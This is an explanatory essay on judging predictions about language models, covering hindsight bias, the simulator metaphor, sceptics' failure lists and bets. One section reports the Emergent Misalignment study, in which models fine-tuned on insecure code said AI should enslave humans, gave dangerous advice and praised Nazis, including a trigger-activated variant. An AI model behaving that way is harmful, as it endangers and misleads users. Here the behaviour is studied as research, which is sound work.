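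In the first experiment, Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some of the facts favoured the British and some the Gurkhas. The students then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group had only the passage. Each of four other groups read an extra sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, so three of those groups read something false. In the version for English speakers, each group had 20 people, and these were their average estimates:

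| Outcome | Estimate by students with no outcome | Estimate by students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such tests using four events, which gave 24 comparisons like the ones in the table. The estimate rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the odds of less likely outcomes tended to increase more.

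The ending students read also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read that the British had won rated its relevance 5.78 out of 7 on average, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. So students found evidence in the passage for whichever ending they were given, including endings Fischhoff had made up. Anna and Ben did something similar when each explained both a successful seating plan and a failed one.

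In the second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without it. The students overestimated how much they would have known. In the third, people overestimated how much others had known. Fischhoff and Beyth likewise found that people generally can't tell how far an outcome has changed their judgement. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students to recall the probabilities they had given before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow. The students tended to remember giving higher figures than they had for events they believed had happened.

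The original experiments have a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants. The researchers behind one of the failures, from 2025, concluded that the 1975 experiment had low replicability. Other kinds of experiment have also found hindsight bias, so it would be odd to dismiss it, but subtracting 10.8 points from a person's remembered confidence would not reliably recover their real forecast.

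Fischhoff also points out that it can be reasonable to change a judgment after learning the outcome. A judge who has seen four similar wars, two of them won by the Gurkhas, learns something from a fifth and may rightly raise the odds for the next one. Similarly, a person who understands language models better after learning a surprising fact about them is mistaken only if they think they understood the models that well all along.

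### Does it matter which came first?

Some philosophers think that the date a theory was proposed has no bearing on how strongly the evidence supports it. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the special virtue of prediction was "altogether imaginary". If two scientists independently arrive at the same theory, one the day before an experiment and the other the day after, the theory is equally likely to be true in both cases. Bayes' rule includes the probability of the result if the theory is true and if it is false, but it has no term for when anyone thought of the theory.

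The philosopher John Worrall agrees that dates don't matter in themselves, but he thinks a result gives a theory real support only if nobody used that result to build the theory. Philosophers call such evidence "use-novel", and it can be quite old. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, and in 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for this without having been adjusted to do so. Most physicists counted the match as strong support for the theory.

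One of Worrall's examples on the other side is a nineteenth-century reply to geology. Faced with fossils that seemed far older than the Bible allowed, the naturalist Philip Gosse suggested that God had created the rocks with the fossils already inside them. This fits every fossil ever found, but only because people can say of any new fossil that God put it there, so the fossils give no reason to believe it.

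It can be hard to tell whether a theorist used a known result to build a theory. In 1913, Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried an earlier version of his theory on Mercury, and it accounted for well under half of the unexplained drift in the planet's orbit. He didn't adjust the final theory to fit, but he knew what answer he wanted. This is harder to check for a metaphor, because there are no equations to inspect.

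Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober offered another reason to care about timing in a 2004 paper on overfitting. A model overfits when it follows the accidents in its data as well as the real pattern. If ten measurements lie roughly along a straight line, a sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through all ten exactly, while the line misses most of them slightly. The line will probably do better on the eleventh. Statisticians can correct for this with a formula from Hirotugu Akaike, which scores a model by

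ln L − k

where L is the probability that the model gives to the data once somebody has tuned it to fit, and k is the number of quantities they could tune. The curve gains on the first term and loses on the second.

Hitchcock and Sober argue that a successful prediction is a sign that the theorist didn't overfit, since nobody can tune a theory to data they don't have. But if we can see the theory, the data and the number of tunable quantities, we can check for overfitting ourselves, and the date of the prediction adds no further evidence.

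We usually can't check how much a metaphor's interpretation was adjusted to fit a result. When people apply "a language model is a simulator" to a new result, they choose a reading of the metaphor and some assumptions that connect it to the result, and these choices act like tunable parameters. Nobody knows how many combinations they could have chosen or how many they tried. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because a metaphor with many possible readings gives no fixed probability for the result until somebody picks one. A prediction dated before the result shows that somebody picked a reading without knowing the answer.

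So Keynes is right about theories with fixed content, but most metaphors don't have fixed content. A retrodiction can still deserve some credit if its author derives it from premises they had already published and can show they added nothing afterwards. Otherwise, a scorer should discount it heavily, and a formula for the discount belongs with the rest of the calculation.

### A result that few people expected

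In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published "Emergent Misalignment". They had fine-tuned finished assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, giving them a short extra round of training on a narrow set of examples. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole.

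The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about topics unrelated to code. In some answers, the models wrote that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice to a bored user, and chose leading Nazis as dinner guests. The effect was strongest in the two models named above, but it was never constant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) noted in *On Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that even when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model gave such answers only about half the time, and that the rate on some other questions was nearer 5%.

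The team used several control experiments to narrow down the cause:

| What the fine-tuning examples contained | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | Misaligned in a good share of answers |
| Secure code | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user had requested for a security class | No broad misalignment |
| Insecure code only when a trigger was present | Misaligned only when the trigger was present |
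| Lists of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911 | Some misalignment |

They also compared these models with others they had trained to accept harmful requests, and those behaved differently. So the effect wasn't simply a loss of the assistant's safety training.

Betley explained that the researchers had originally trained the insecure-code models for a different project, on whether models can describe their own habits. When the team asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves lower than usual. The researchers then tested whether the rating was accurate.

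Before releasing the paper, they surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, giving them a long list of possible findings and asking how surprising each would be. The list mixed the real findings with other plausible ones, so respondents couldn't tell which had happened. According to Evans, respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. A later study of the same effect, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), likewise describes the survey as showing that experts hadn't expected it, and treats this as evidence of a gap in researchers' understanding.

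The survey is good evidence because the team collected it before hindsight could affect the replies, and because the decoys hid the answer. But a rating of surprise isn't a probability, and a scorer would want to know how many people replied and what views they held. If none of them thought of language models as simulators, the survey shows that the field didn't expect the result, but it doesn't show whether people who use the simulator framing expected it.

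### "Of course we expected that"

After the announcement, several people said the result was unsurprising. One commenter told Evans that if you train a model to undermine people in one area, you should expect it to do so in others. Evans replied that the surveyed researchers hadn't expected it. The commenter accepted this and said he disagreed with the researchers. He may well have disagreed, but he hadn't said so before the result.

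A few people gave more careful accounts of what they had thought. The writer Colin Fraser said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. The earlier prediction was that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Mowshowitz judged it correct but worth little here, which seems right, because it would fit almost any side effect, including a model becoming rude or answering in rhyme. Mowshowitz also considered a 2024 paper, which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. That finding is consistent with emergent misalignment, but nobody could have used it to predict that a model would praise Hitler.

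janus thought that very few people would have expected the result, and complained of seeing "orders of magnitude more people claiming things are obvious after the fact than predictions". janus didn't claim to have predicted it either. The same comments did include a forecast, made without having read the paper, that the effect would be weaker and shallower in weaker models and stronger in stronger ones. That could have turned out to be wrong.

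The most precise forecast in Mowshowitz's post came from Claude 3.7. He had listed some follow-up experiments and discussed them with the model, which put an 85% chance on the effect also appearing in a base model. Betley and colleagues did report the effect in a base model. Before counting the forecast as a hit, a scorer would need to check that this result first appeared in a version of their paper later than the post.

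### The simulator explanation

Some defenders of the simulator framing now say that emergent misalignment is obvious once you think of the model as a simulator. On their account, post-training makes a model strongly favour helpful, harmless and honest characters, who don't slip security holes into other people's code. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples of this therefore shifts probability towards characters who would do it, such as a spy, a resentful employee, an internet troll, or a teaching assistant preparing exercises. The spy and the teaching assistant would answer a question about dinner guests pleasantly, but the troll would be offensive about everything, so some answers to unrelated questions should be vile.

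The explanation also covers the control experiments. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful character would write it, so training on that code wouldn't favour trolls. Training on lists of sinister numbers would, because a troll would add such numbers to a list.

But a defender could have used the same characters to explain the opposite result. If the fine-tuned models had stayed polite, the defender could have said that a spy keeps up appearances and a teaching assistant has nothing to hide. Whether the theory predicts broad misbehaviour depends on how much probability the troll gets, and nobody had published a figure. In hindsight, one defender would give the troll at most about 20%.

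Even a low probability of broad misbehaviour could have earned the simulator framing a lot of credit. Suppose the framing had given it a probability of 20% and its rivals 2%. The result would then have favoured the framing by ten to one. If the models had behaved well, the framing would have lost little, since 80% isn't much below 98%. So a defender can consistently say that the result is strong evidence for the framing and that its absence would have been only weak evidence against it. But both numbers were made up after the result was known. The survey suggests that most researchers would have given a low probability, but those who knew the simulator framing may have given a low one too.

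Dearnaley now argues that the theory makes the result unsurprising, but he concedes that nobody guided by it found and published the effect before Betley's team. He says that members of the team had read janus's essay and were still surprised, and explains this by saying they weren't applying the theory at the time. That is plausible, but it means that knowing the metaphor wasn't enough to predict the result. Someone also had to choose the right characters and guess how common they were.

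Other explanations appeared within days. Fraser suggested that training a model against one of its earlier lessons reverses the others as well. Mowshowitz thought that the model had learned to break norms in general, as people sometimes do on purpose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, suggested that good things had become tangled together in the model, so that training against one moved it away from all of them. He said he wouldn't have predicted the outcome. The sinister numbers count somewhat against Fraser's idea, since OpenAI had probably never trained GPT-4o to avoid them. The other two are harder to distinguish from the simulator explanation.

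In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) tested why the misbehaviour spreads. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area, but that this requires an extra penalty during training. The general solution, in which the misbehaviour spreads, fits the training examples better and is more robust to disturbance. It also has more influence on the kind of text the model saw in its original training. Both a defender of the simulator framing and Yudkowsky could cite this last finding in support of their views, because it suggests that the model is drawing on something it had learned from human writing.

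### The one dated candidate

Dearnaley also claims that he predicted emergent misalignment in *Goodbye, Shoggoth*, more than a year before the paper. A scorer can check this claim. An older post on the same forum, *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, automatically lists later posts that link to it, and that list dates his post to 9 January 2024. The forum's version history also includes a copy from 25 January 2024 that contains the passage he relies on. Both records come from one website, but the date is good enough because there is no sign that anyone altered them and the result was still 13 months away.

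The wording is less helpful to him. The passage is about reinforcement learning with human graders. It points out that a base model has already learned flattery, false confidence and every other manipulative trick from human writing. If an assistant happens to try one on a grader and it works, the training rewards it and the assistant does it more. The post says this is why such assistants are often long-winded and flattering, and sound confident when they are wrong.

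Users had been complaining about flattery and false confidence well before January 2024, so that part of the passage explains something already known. The passage also describes training that rewards a trick and produces more of the same trick. Nothing in it implies the result of Betley and colleagues' experiment, in which training a model to write insecure code led to quite different kinds of bad behaviour, such as recommending Nazis as dinner guests. Dearnaley acknowledges that he was thinking mainly of deceit, though he says he meant the point to apply to bad behaviour generally.

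Dearnaley deserves credit for a narrower claim, that a base model already contains the makings of a malicious character and that careless post-training can bring them out. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (Dearnaley, 2023) had taken up the danger of deceitful AI three weeks before the 2024 post. A scorer should record the narrower claim as a dated prediction of his, along with everything else in the 2024 post that the search rule picks up, including anything that turned out to be wrong. The scorer should record emergent misalignment itself as a retrodiction, both for him and for the simulator framing in general.

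The explanation can still earn credit by predicting results its users don't yet know. Matthew Khoriaty tried one such test with a base model and no fine-tuning. He wrote a prompt that looked like an internet forum, in which one user kept answering requests with insecure code, and then measured how often that user's later posts were sexist. The rate was 21%, against 7% when the code was sound. For another user on the same forum, the rate was 16%, though that rise fell just short of statistical significance. One reading is that the model treats the whole forum as nasty, not just the one user as a troll. That reading also came after the results, but anyone who believes it can publish a prediction for a different model and a different kind of forum before running the test.

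## Lists of failures stated in advance

Sceptics of language models have written down more of their expectations than most people in this debate, because they often publish examples of what the models get wrong. An example becomes a prediction when the sceptic adds that models of some kind will keep getting it wrong. A failure list is a published set of such tasks, which anyone can give to a later model.

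"Language models can't plan a wedding" is too vague to score. Suppose Anna writes instead: "Before the end of 2027, no model trained only to predict text will solve more than 5 of the 20 seating puzzles in this file. If one does, I'll stop saying that such models can't plan." She has now specified the test items, the systems she means, the deadline, how many correct answers would prove her wrong, and what she would conclude if a model passed. Without the last part, she could accept the result and keep saying that such models can't plan. Most published lists lack at least one of these five parts.

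### The octopus, the bear and the sum

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it. Because that intent concerns something outside language, they think a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In their story, an octopus listens in on two islanders' messages through a cable, then cuts the cable and answers one of them in place of the other. It gets through the small talk. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply often followed similar messages. But when she is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

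The authors used the same emergency as a prompt for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and printed the first five continuations without picking the best. One included instructions to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. Another included advice to place the sticks over one's head. They also had GPT-2 continue "Three plus five equals". Four of the continuations began with seven, six, ten and five, and one was a story that didn't give a number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

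The sum is almost a usable item. Its wording is fixed, and the paper defines a language model as any system trained only to predict strings, so "pure LM" covers base models and leaves out most assistants. The paper gives no date, but a claim about what a kind of system can never do doesn't need one.

The prediction failed almost at once. OpenAI announced GPT-3, a base model, a little over five weeks before the paper's conference in July 2020. The blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022) that GPT-3's developers listed three-digit arithmetic among its new abilities, so three plus five should have given it little trouble. If the prediction had come true, a scorer would have to ask whether the authors had already heard about GPT-3, but it earns no credit because it was wrong.

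The failure is harder to interpret because Bender and Koller didn't say what they would conclude from a correct answer. A parrot could learn this sum, which must appear on thousands of web pages, so a defender can say that GPT-3 had memorised the words and still knew nothing about numbers. That may be true, but Bender and Koller introduced arithmetic as a task that requires a system to connect language to a world outside it, so anyone who now says that memory is enough has dropped that premise.

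The assistants of 2026 do far harder mathematics and give usable advice about bears, but they don't settle the argument either, because "Climbing towards NLU" exempts most systems like them. Its argument doesn't apply to a model whose training links text to photographs, or includes exercises that mark one sentence as following from another. The paper even grants that a system might learn what Java programs do from the tests that programmers store alongside the code, if its developers had equipped it to recognise those tests. Post-training supplies a good deal of this kind of information. A fair trial of the bear prompt would need a base model trained only on text, and somebody would have to decide how good the advice must be.

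*To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, calls the octopus scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". That seems right for the story about the cable. But Bender and Koller also ran the bear prompt on GPT-2 and took its useless answers as a sign that it didn't know what the words meant. If bad answers count in favour of their view, good answers from a base model should count against it, at least a little.

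Bender and Koller announced one reinterpretation in advance. Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller concede that if these systems ever matched ordinary ones, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. They write that a "perhaps surprising consequence" of their argument would then be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They deserve credit for saying this openly. A scorer can rule out translation as a test, since they have an answer ready for either result.

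### Marcus's questions for GPT-2

Gary Marcus, who thinks that reasoning requires explicit symbols, published a longer set of examples in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. He typed the beginning of a passage and let GPT-2 finish it. When he described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie each, it gave 24 cookies. It wrote that someone who grew up in Athens spoke fluent Greek, but that someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole. GPT-2's accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced the month before.

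Marcus disagreed with Bender and Koller about what was missing. He called it absurd to excuse GPT-2 because it had only text to learn from, since people can understand a six-word story without any pictures. He thought the model needed more built-in structure, like the structure some psychologists believe children have for objects, space and time. He treated GPT-2 as an expensive test of the idea, associated with John Locke, that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, and wrote that "so far it has failed".

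The words "so far" limit what a scorer can conclude from the essay. It has fixed items, a date and a named system, but Marcus didn't forecast how GPT-2's successors would do or set a pass mark. A later model that answers every question correctly therefore doesn't show that he predicted wrongly in January 2020. If that model is a larger one of much the same kind, though, its success weakens his argument that the failures were a reason to try a different approach.

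In *My Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Alexander reported trying nine of these prompts on an improved version of GPT-3. GPT-2 had failed all nine, and the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. He also tried a similar prompt of his own for each one, to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data, and found no sign that it had. He then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed in an August 2020 article by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and he scored the new version 4.5 out of 6.

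Some of the marking is debatable. Marcus had expected English, but the new model wrote that a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. Alexander points out that Americans don't tell one another that they speak fluent English, so a continuation about a bilingual speaker is natural. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the person's first language, the model answered English. He may well be right that the original was a poor question, but a scorer who lets one side reword a question that went badly has to give every other item a second wording too.

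Alexander also gave the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, which corresponds to 11 and 9.5 points out of 15. One child is a very small sample, and the comparison favoured her because earlier models had failed all of these questions. Still, nobody would conclude from her four wrong answers that she has no idea how the world works, so a similar number of wrong answers can't prove that about a language model. Alexander then gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a deep-learning language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems. He suggested this might mean, for example, that it could beat a ten-year-old.

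### Retesting only the failures

Davis and Marcus (2022) answered Alexander in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by running nearly all of their 2020 prompts on the new version of GPT-3, including those the old version had passed. GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of 157 tests in 2020 and 50% of 80 tests in 2022. Samples of this size would often differ by five points through chance alone.

They also pointed out that Alexander had retested only old failures, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. For example, when two of six frogs left a log and three more joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

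Retesting only the failures biases the result, because GPT-3 picked its words partly at random and could fail a prompt on one run and pass it on the next. Suppose it had a 45% chance of passing any prompt on any run. Someone who retested six failures on the same unchanged model would have about a 26% chance of seeing four or more passes. This figure is too high because some prompts were harder than others, but a fair retest still has to include the prompts that GPT-3 originally passed.

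Davis and Marcus graded their own test strictly. For example, they failed an answer about eating soup without a spoon because it suggested asking for a fork, though they considered the rest of it fine. They also reported that the new version was much less likely to give bizarre answers and that its errors were subtler. A count of strict successes doesn't capture either change.

GPT-4 ended the argument about the prompts Alexander used. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 LessWrong post, reports that it answered all 15 correctly. The list has been of little use for comparing leading models since then, because a newer model that answers every prompt correctly has only matched GPT-4.

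### Five things for 2029

Marcus's list from 2022 is much closer to a proper forecast. Elon Musk had written that he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as flexible and reliable as a person, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus named five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and offered to bet $100,000. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of them. Musk didn't reply.

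| What AI would not be able to do in 2029 | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives | Whether the film must be new |
| Read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | How many right answers count as reliable, and whether the novel must be new |
| Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen | Which dishes, and how many kitchens |
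| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking to a non-expert | Whether any program of that length is free of bugs |
| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | What share of proofs |

The coding item is the hardest to judge as written. Human programmers would fail it too, since large programs nearly always contain bugs. Manifold's prediction market on the item, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, adds "reasonably" because its creator considered "bug-free" silly and untestable. Traders there have put the chance of success at 80%.

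Program length alone is no longer much of an obstacle. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, describes MirrorCode, a test in which a model must rebuild a program it can run without seeing the source code. The programs include gotree, a 16,000-line tool for handling evolutionary trees, and pkl, Apple's configuration language, which has 61,000 lines. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and coped only with simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. But a working program is a far more exact guide than a description in plain language, so a scorer should treat MirrorCode as good evidence that AI will beat this item, not as proof that it already has.

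AI systems can now put research-level proofs into a form that a computer can check, so the outcome of the proof item depends on what "arbitrary" means. The item gives no pass mark, but another market, Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to take an arbitrary proof*, sets one at 75% of the proofs that mathematicians post on the main preprint server in 2029. Traders have put the chance of an AI reaching that mark at 70%.

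Current models can also take in a whole novel and answer questions about it. Alexander read this item more strictly in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022). He thought Marcus must mean a novel that nobody had ever discussed, because a model of the time could already talk about *Les Misérables*. Marcus has since included a similar condition in a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* specifies a "previously unseen" film and forbids the system to read reviews. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in hardware.

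Forecasters expect Marcus's prediction to fail. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage about* gives a 96% chance that AI will achieve more than two of the five tasks on his list before 2030, with 99% for the novel and 90% for the proofs. Marcus can lose before 2029, since an ability that AI has in 2026 is unlikely to be gone by then, but he can't win until that year. In June 2024 he added that a single system must manage all three tasks, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". This requirement fits the purpose of the list, and he labelled it as a later clarification, but it makes the test harder to pass. A scorer should report the result with and without the requirement.

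The list covers AI of every kind, so it does not cleanly test the description of today's AI as largely pattern recognition that Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) give in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong about*. A language model joined to a symbolic reasoning program could pass, and Marcus could fairly reply that he had recommended such hybrids for years. People can also dispute whether current reasoning models count as language models. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a 2025 LessWrong post, treats them as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, so their successes count against sceptics of language models. Someone who thinks the extra training makes them a different kind of system would not count those successes. Anyone using the list to test "it's only autocomplete" must first decide which systems the claim covers.

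### Old questions and new ones

Marcus replied to Alexander's retest the day after it appeared, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*. He accepts that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up. But he says the real question is whether models are still generally weak at biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, at keeping track of objects and people, and at avoiding non sequiturs. He adds that companies keep their training data secret, so they may have trained the newer models on his examples.

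He has a point about published questions, since a company might add them to the training data on purpose or collect them by accident along with the rest of the web. One commenter on the GPT-4 post doubted that accidental collection would help much, because articles about a model's blunders quote the wrong answers, and a mere parrot would learn to repeat those. But Alexander's post had also printed several correct answers, which weakens this argument. Another commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Rewording is the right kind of test, but a couple of prompts is thin evidence.

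Critics of Marcus complain that he never has to lose. Alexander describes a cycle in which a sceptic shows that a model fails at some trivial task, a bigger model succeeds, and the sceptic finds a slightly less trivial task. This can go on for ever because there are always new questions. Alexander concedes that a corrected error doesn't prove intelligence, since the 1960s chatbot ELIZA would still be a very simple program if engineers stopped it from saying hello mid-conversation. A commenter on the GPT-4 post defends the sceptics more directly, arguing that nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility, so people can only keep looking for important abilities that the models lack. This search is a sensible way to decide whether to call a system general, but it doesn't predict which abilities the next model will lack.

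Marcus did offer a bet on failures in general. He wrote that if OpenAI gave him and Davis free access to GPT-4, they would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same thing. Since both predicted failures, finding some would not have favoured either man's view.

Whether a critic finds errors also depends on how many questions the critic tries. Marcus and Davis were able to run about 150 tests on GPT-3 through borrowed access. If a model gets one simple question in 100 wrong, a critic who tries 150 has a 78% chance of finding at least one error. If it gets only one in 1,000 wrong, the chance is 14%, but 3,000 attempts raise it to 95%. Readers who see only the errors can't tell which model makes them more often.

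Prediction markets on the general phenomenon have a related problem, because traders decide what belongs on the list of failures after they have seen the items. Manifold's *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to make egregious errors* has drawn questions about whether a system with a separate filter for trick prompts would qualify. Traders also argue over mistakes that come from how software splits words into tokens. In the comments on Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, one person suggested asking a model to keep a password secret. Another objected that this tests gullibility, and that most people would give up the password for $10,000.

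In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that each larger model will avoid its predecessor's blunders, but he says that even if it did, this wouldn't show that AGI was getting closer. On that view, failure on these questions is hardly evidence against AGI either.

After GPT-4 came out, Marcus complained that nobody could anticipate which problems it would handle, because OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its training data. That was a fair criticism of OpenAI, but it also means that he couldn't predict from his own theory where GPT-4 would fail. In the GPT-4 post, he was asked for new prompts that would make GPT-4 look foolish and would mostly still work on GPT-5. Such a set would have been a real forecast about the general phenomenon, provided nobody could train on it.

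### Held-out items

A held-out item is a question like the published ones, but its author has kept it secret or written it later, so no system can have trained on it. The two sides agree on a rule for producing the questions without seeing the questions. This lets Marcus test the general phenomenon on fresh items and assures his critics that nobody will choose the items to suit the result.

Suppose Anna predicts that no language model released before 2028 will be able to keep track of objects as well as people do. She and Ben agree on a one-page description of the test questions. Each gives a story of under 80 words in which people move several everyday objects around, then asks where one of the objects is. They rule out questions that depend on spelling. Ten writers who haven't seen Marcus's prompts produce 30 questions each. The writers may not try their questions on a model first, because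 they would be tempted to keep only the ones it failed. The scorer draws 100 at random for the first test and locks away the other 200.

Fifty adults then answer the same 100 questions under the same instructions and average 94%. This comparison is needed because people also make mistakes. In the discussion of GPT-4, somebody asked for the third letter of the third word of a sentence, the model gave the wrong letter, and one reader admitted missing the error. After seeing the human result, but before anyone runs a model, Anna and Ben set the pass mark at 90 correct answers, with one attempt at each question.

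A model now gets 19 of 20 published questions right but only 71 of the 100 new ones, so Anna's prediction stands. The gap suggests that the model had learned the published questions, though they may have been easier. A year later, another model gets 96 of the next 100 right, so her prediction has failed. She may add that models still can't follow the plot of a film, but that is a new prediction, and the scorer records it separately.

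A short list makes it easier for a model to pass by luck. A model that gets 80% right in the long run has less than a 1% chance of reaching 90 out of 100. If Anna and Ben had used ten questions and asked for nine correct answers, the same model would have passed 38% of the time. Most published lists are too short to support a pass mark near the human score.

A company can store whatever people send to its models, so held-out questions don't stay secret for long, and the scorer should use each batch only once. Developers can also train a model on thousands of stories about misplaced objects without seeing Anna's. A pass by that model would show skill with such stories and perhaps not much else. To test Marcus's wider claim, a scorer would need questions from all six of his areas, with a pass mark for each.

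### A test that rivals designed together

Anna's test can count against only her own view. If the models fail it, that doesn't count against Ben's view unless he had predicted that they would pass. Consciousness researchers have used a stronger design, called an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand which results would count against each theory.

The Cogitate Consortium used this design to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it through a wide network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Supporters call the sudden start of this broadcast "ignition". According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how closely the parts of a system act on one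 another, and its supporters look for it mainly towards the back of the cortex.

These ideas predict different brain activity in a person looking at a picture. Workspace theorists expected ignition in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appeared and again when it vanished, since what the person experiences changes both times. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the cortex to stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture.

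Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published their plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, more than two years before the main results appeared in *Nature*. The co-authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading workspace theorist, and Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories and colleagues who favoured neither agreed on the criteria for passing and failing.

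Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested 256 people with brain scans that track blood flow, sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields, and electrodes inside the skull. The results challenged a central prediction of each theory. The researchers did not find the ignition in the prefrontal cortex that global neuronal workspace theory predicted when pictures vanished, or the lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted.

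*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on measurement in consciousness research, explains why weak instruments can't account for the missing ignition. The same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the pictures appeared, and other parts of the brain responded clearly when they vanished. Theorists can usually blame weak instruments when a predicted signal doesn't appear, but this experiment had checked that bridging assumption. Anna and Ben could run a similar check by including some very easy questions. If a model failed those too, they would suspect the wording or the software before drawing any conclusion about object tracking.

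The consortium did not declare either theory refuted. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists may reasonably keep the core of a theory after a failed prediction and revise the assumptions around it. He judged a theory by whether such revisions led to successful new predictions or only explained away old failures. Workspace theorists published their own interpretation of the data. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* adds that some other theories of consciousness make the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so the missing ignition is a problem for them too.

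Agreement in advance therefore didn't make anyone give up a theory, but it did limit what they could say afterwards. Dehaene and Tononi both co-authored the *Nature* paper, so neither can easily claim that an opponent invented the test or misread his theory. Supporters of both theories have since committed to another round of tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for experiments on monkeys and mice, and Tononi is again a co-author, along with the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache.

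## Public bets

Two people who disagree about language models can agree on a bet in an afternoon, though most such opponents will never design an experiment together. They need terms, a date and somebody to rule on disputes, and each has a reason to refuse terms that favour the other. In June 2022, Scott Alexander and a reader who calls himself Vitor bet on whether AI could draw five odd scenes. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a much broader bet in December 2024, about what AI could do by the end of 2027.

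### Five pictures for $100

In 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that draws what a written prompt describes. It could draw most of the things people named, but it often combined them wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Researchers call the missing ability compositionality, which means working out the meaning of a phrase from its parts and how they fit together.

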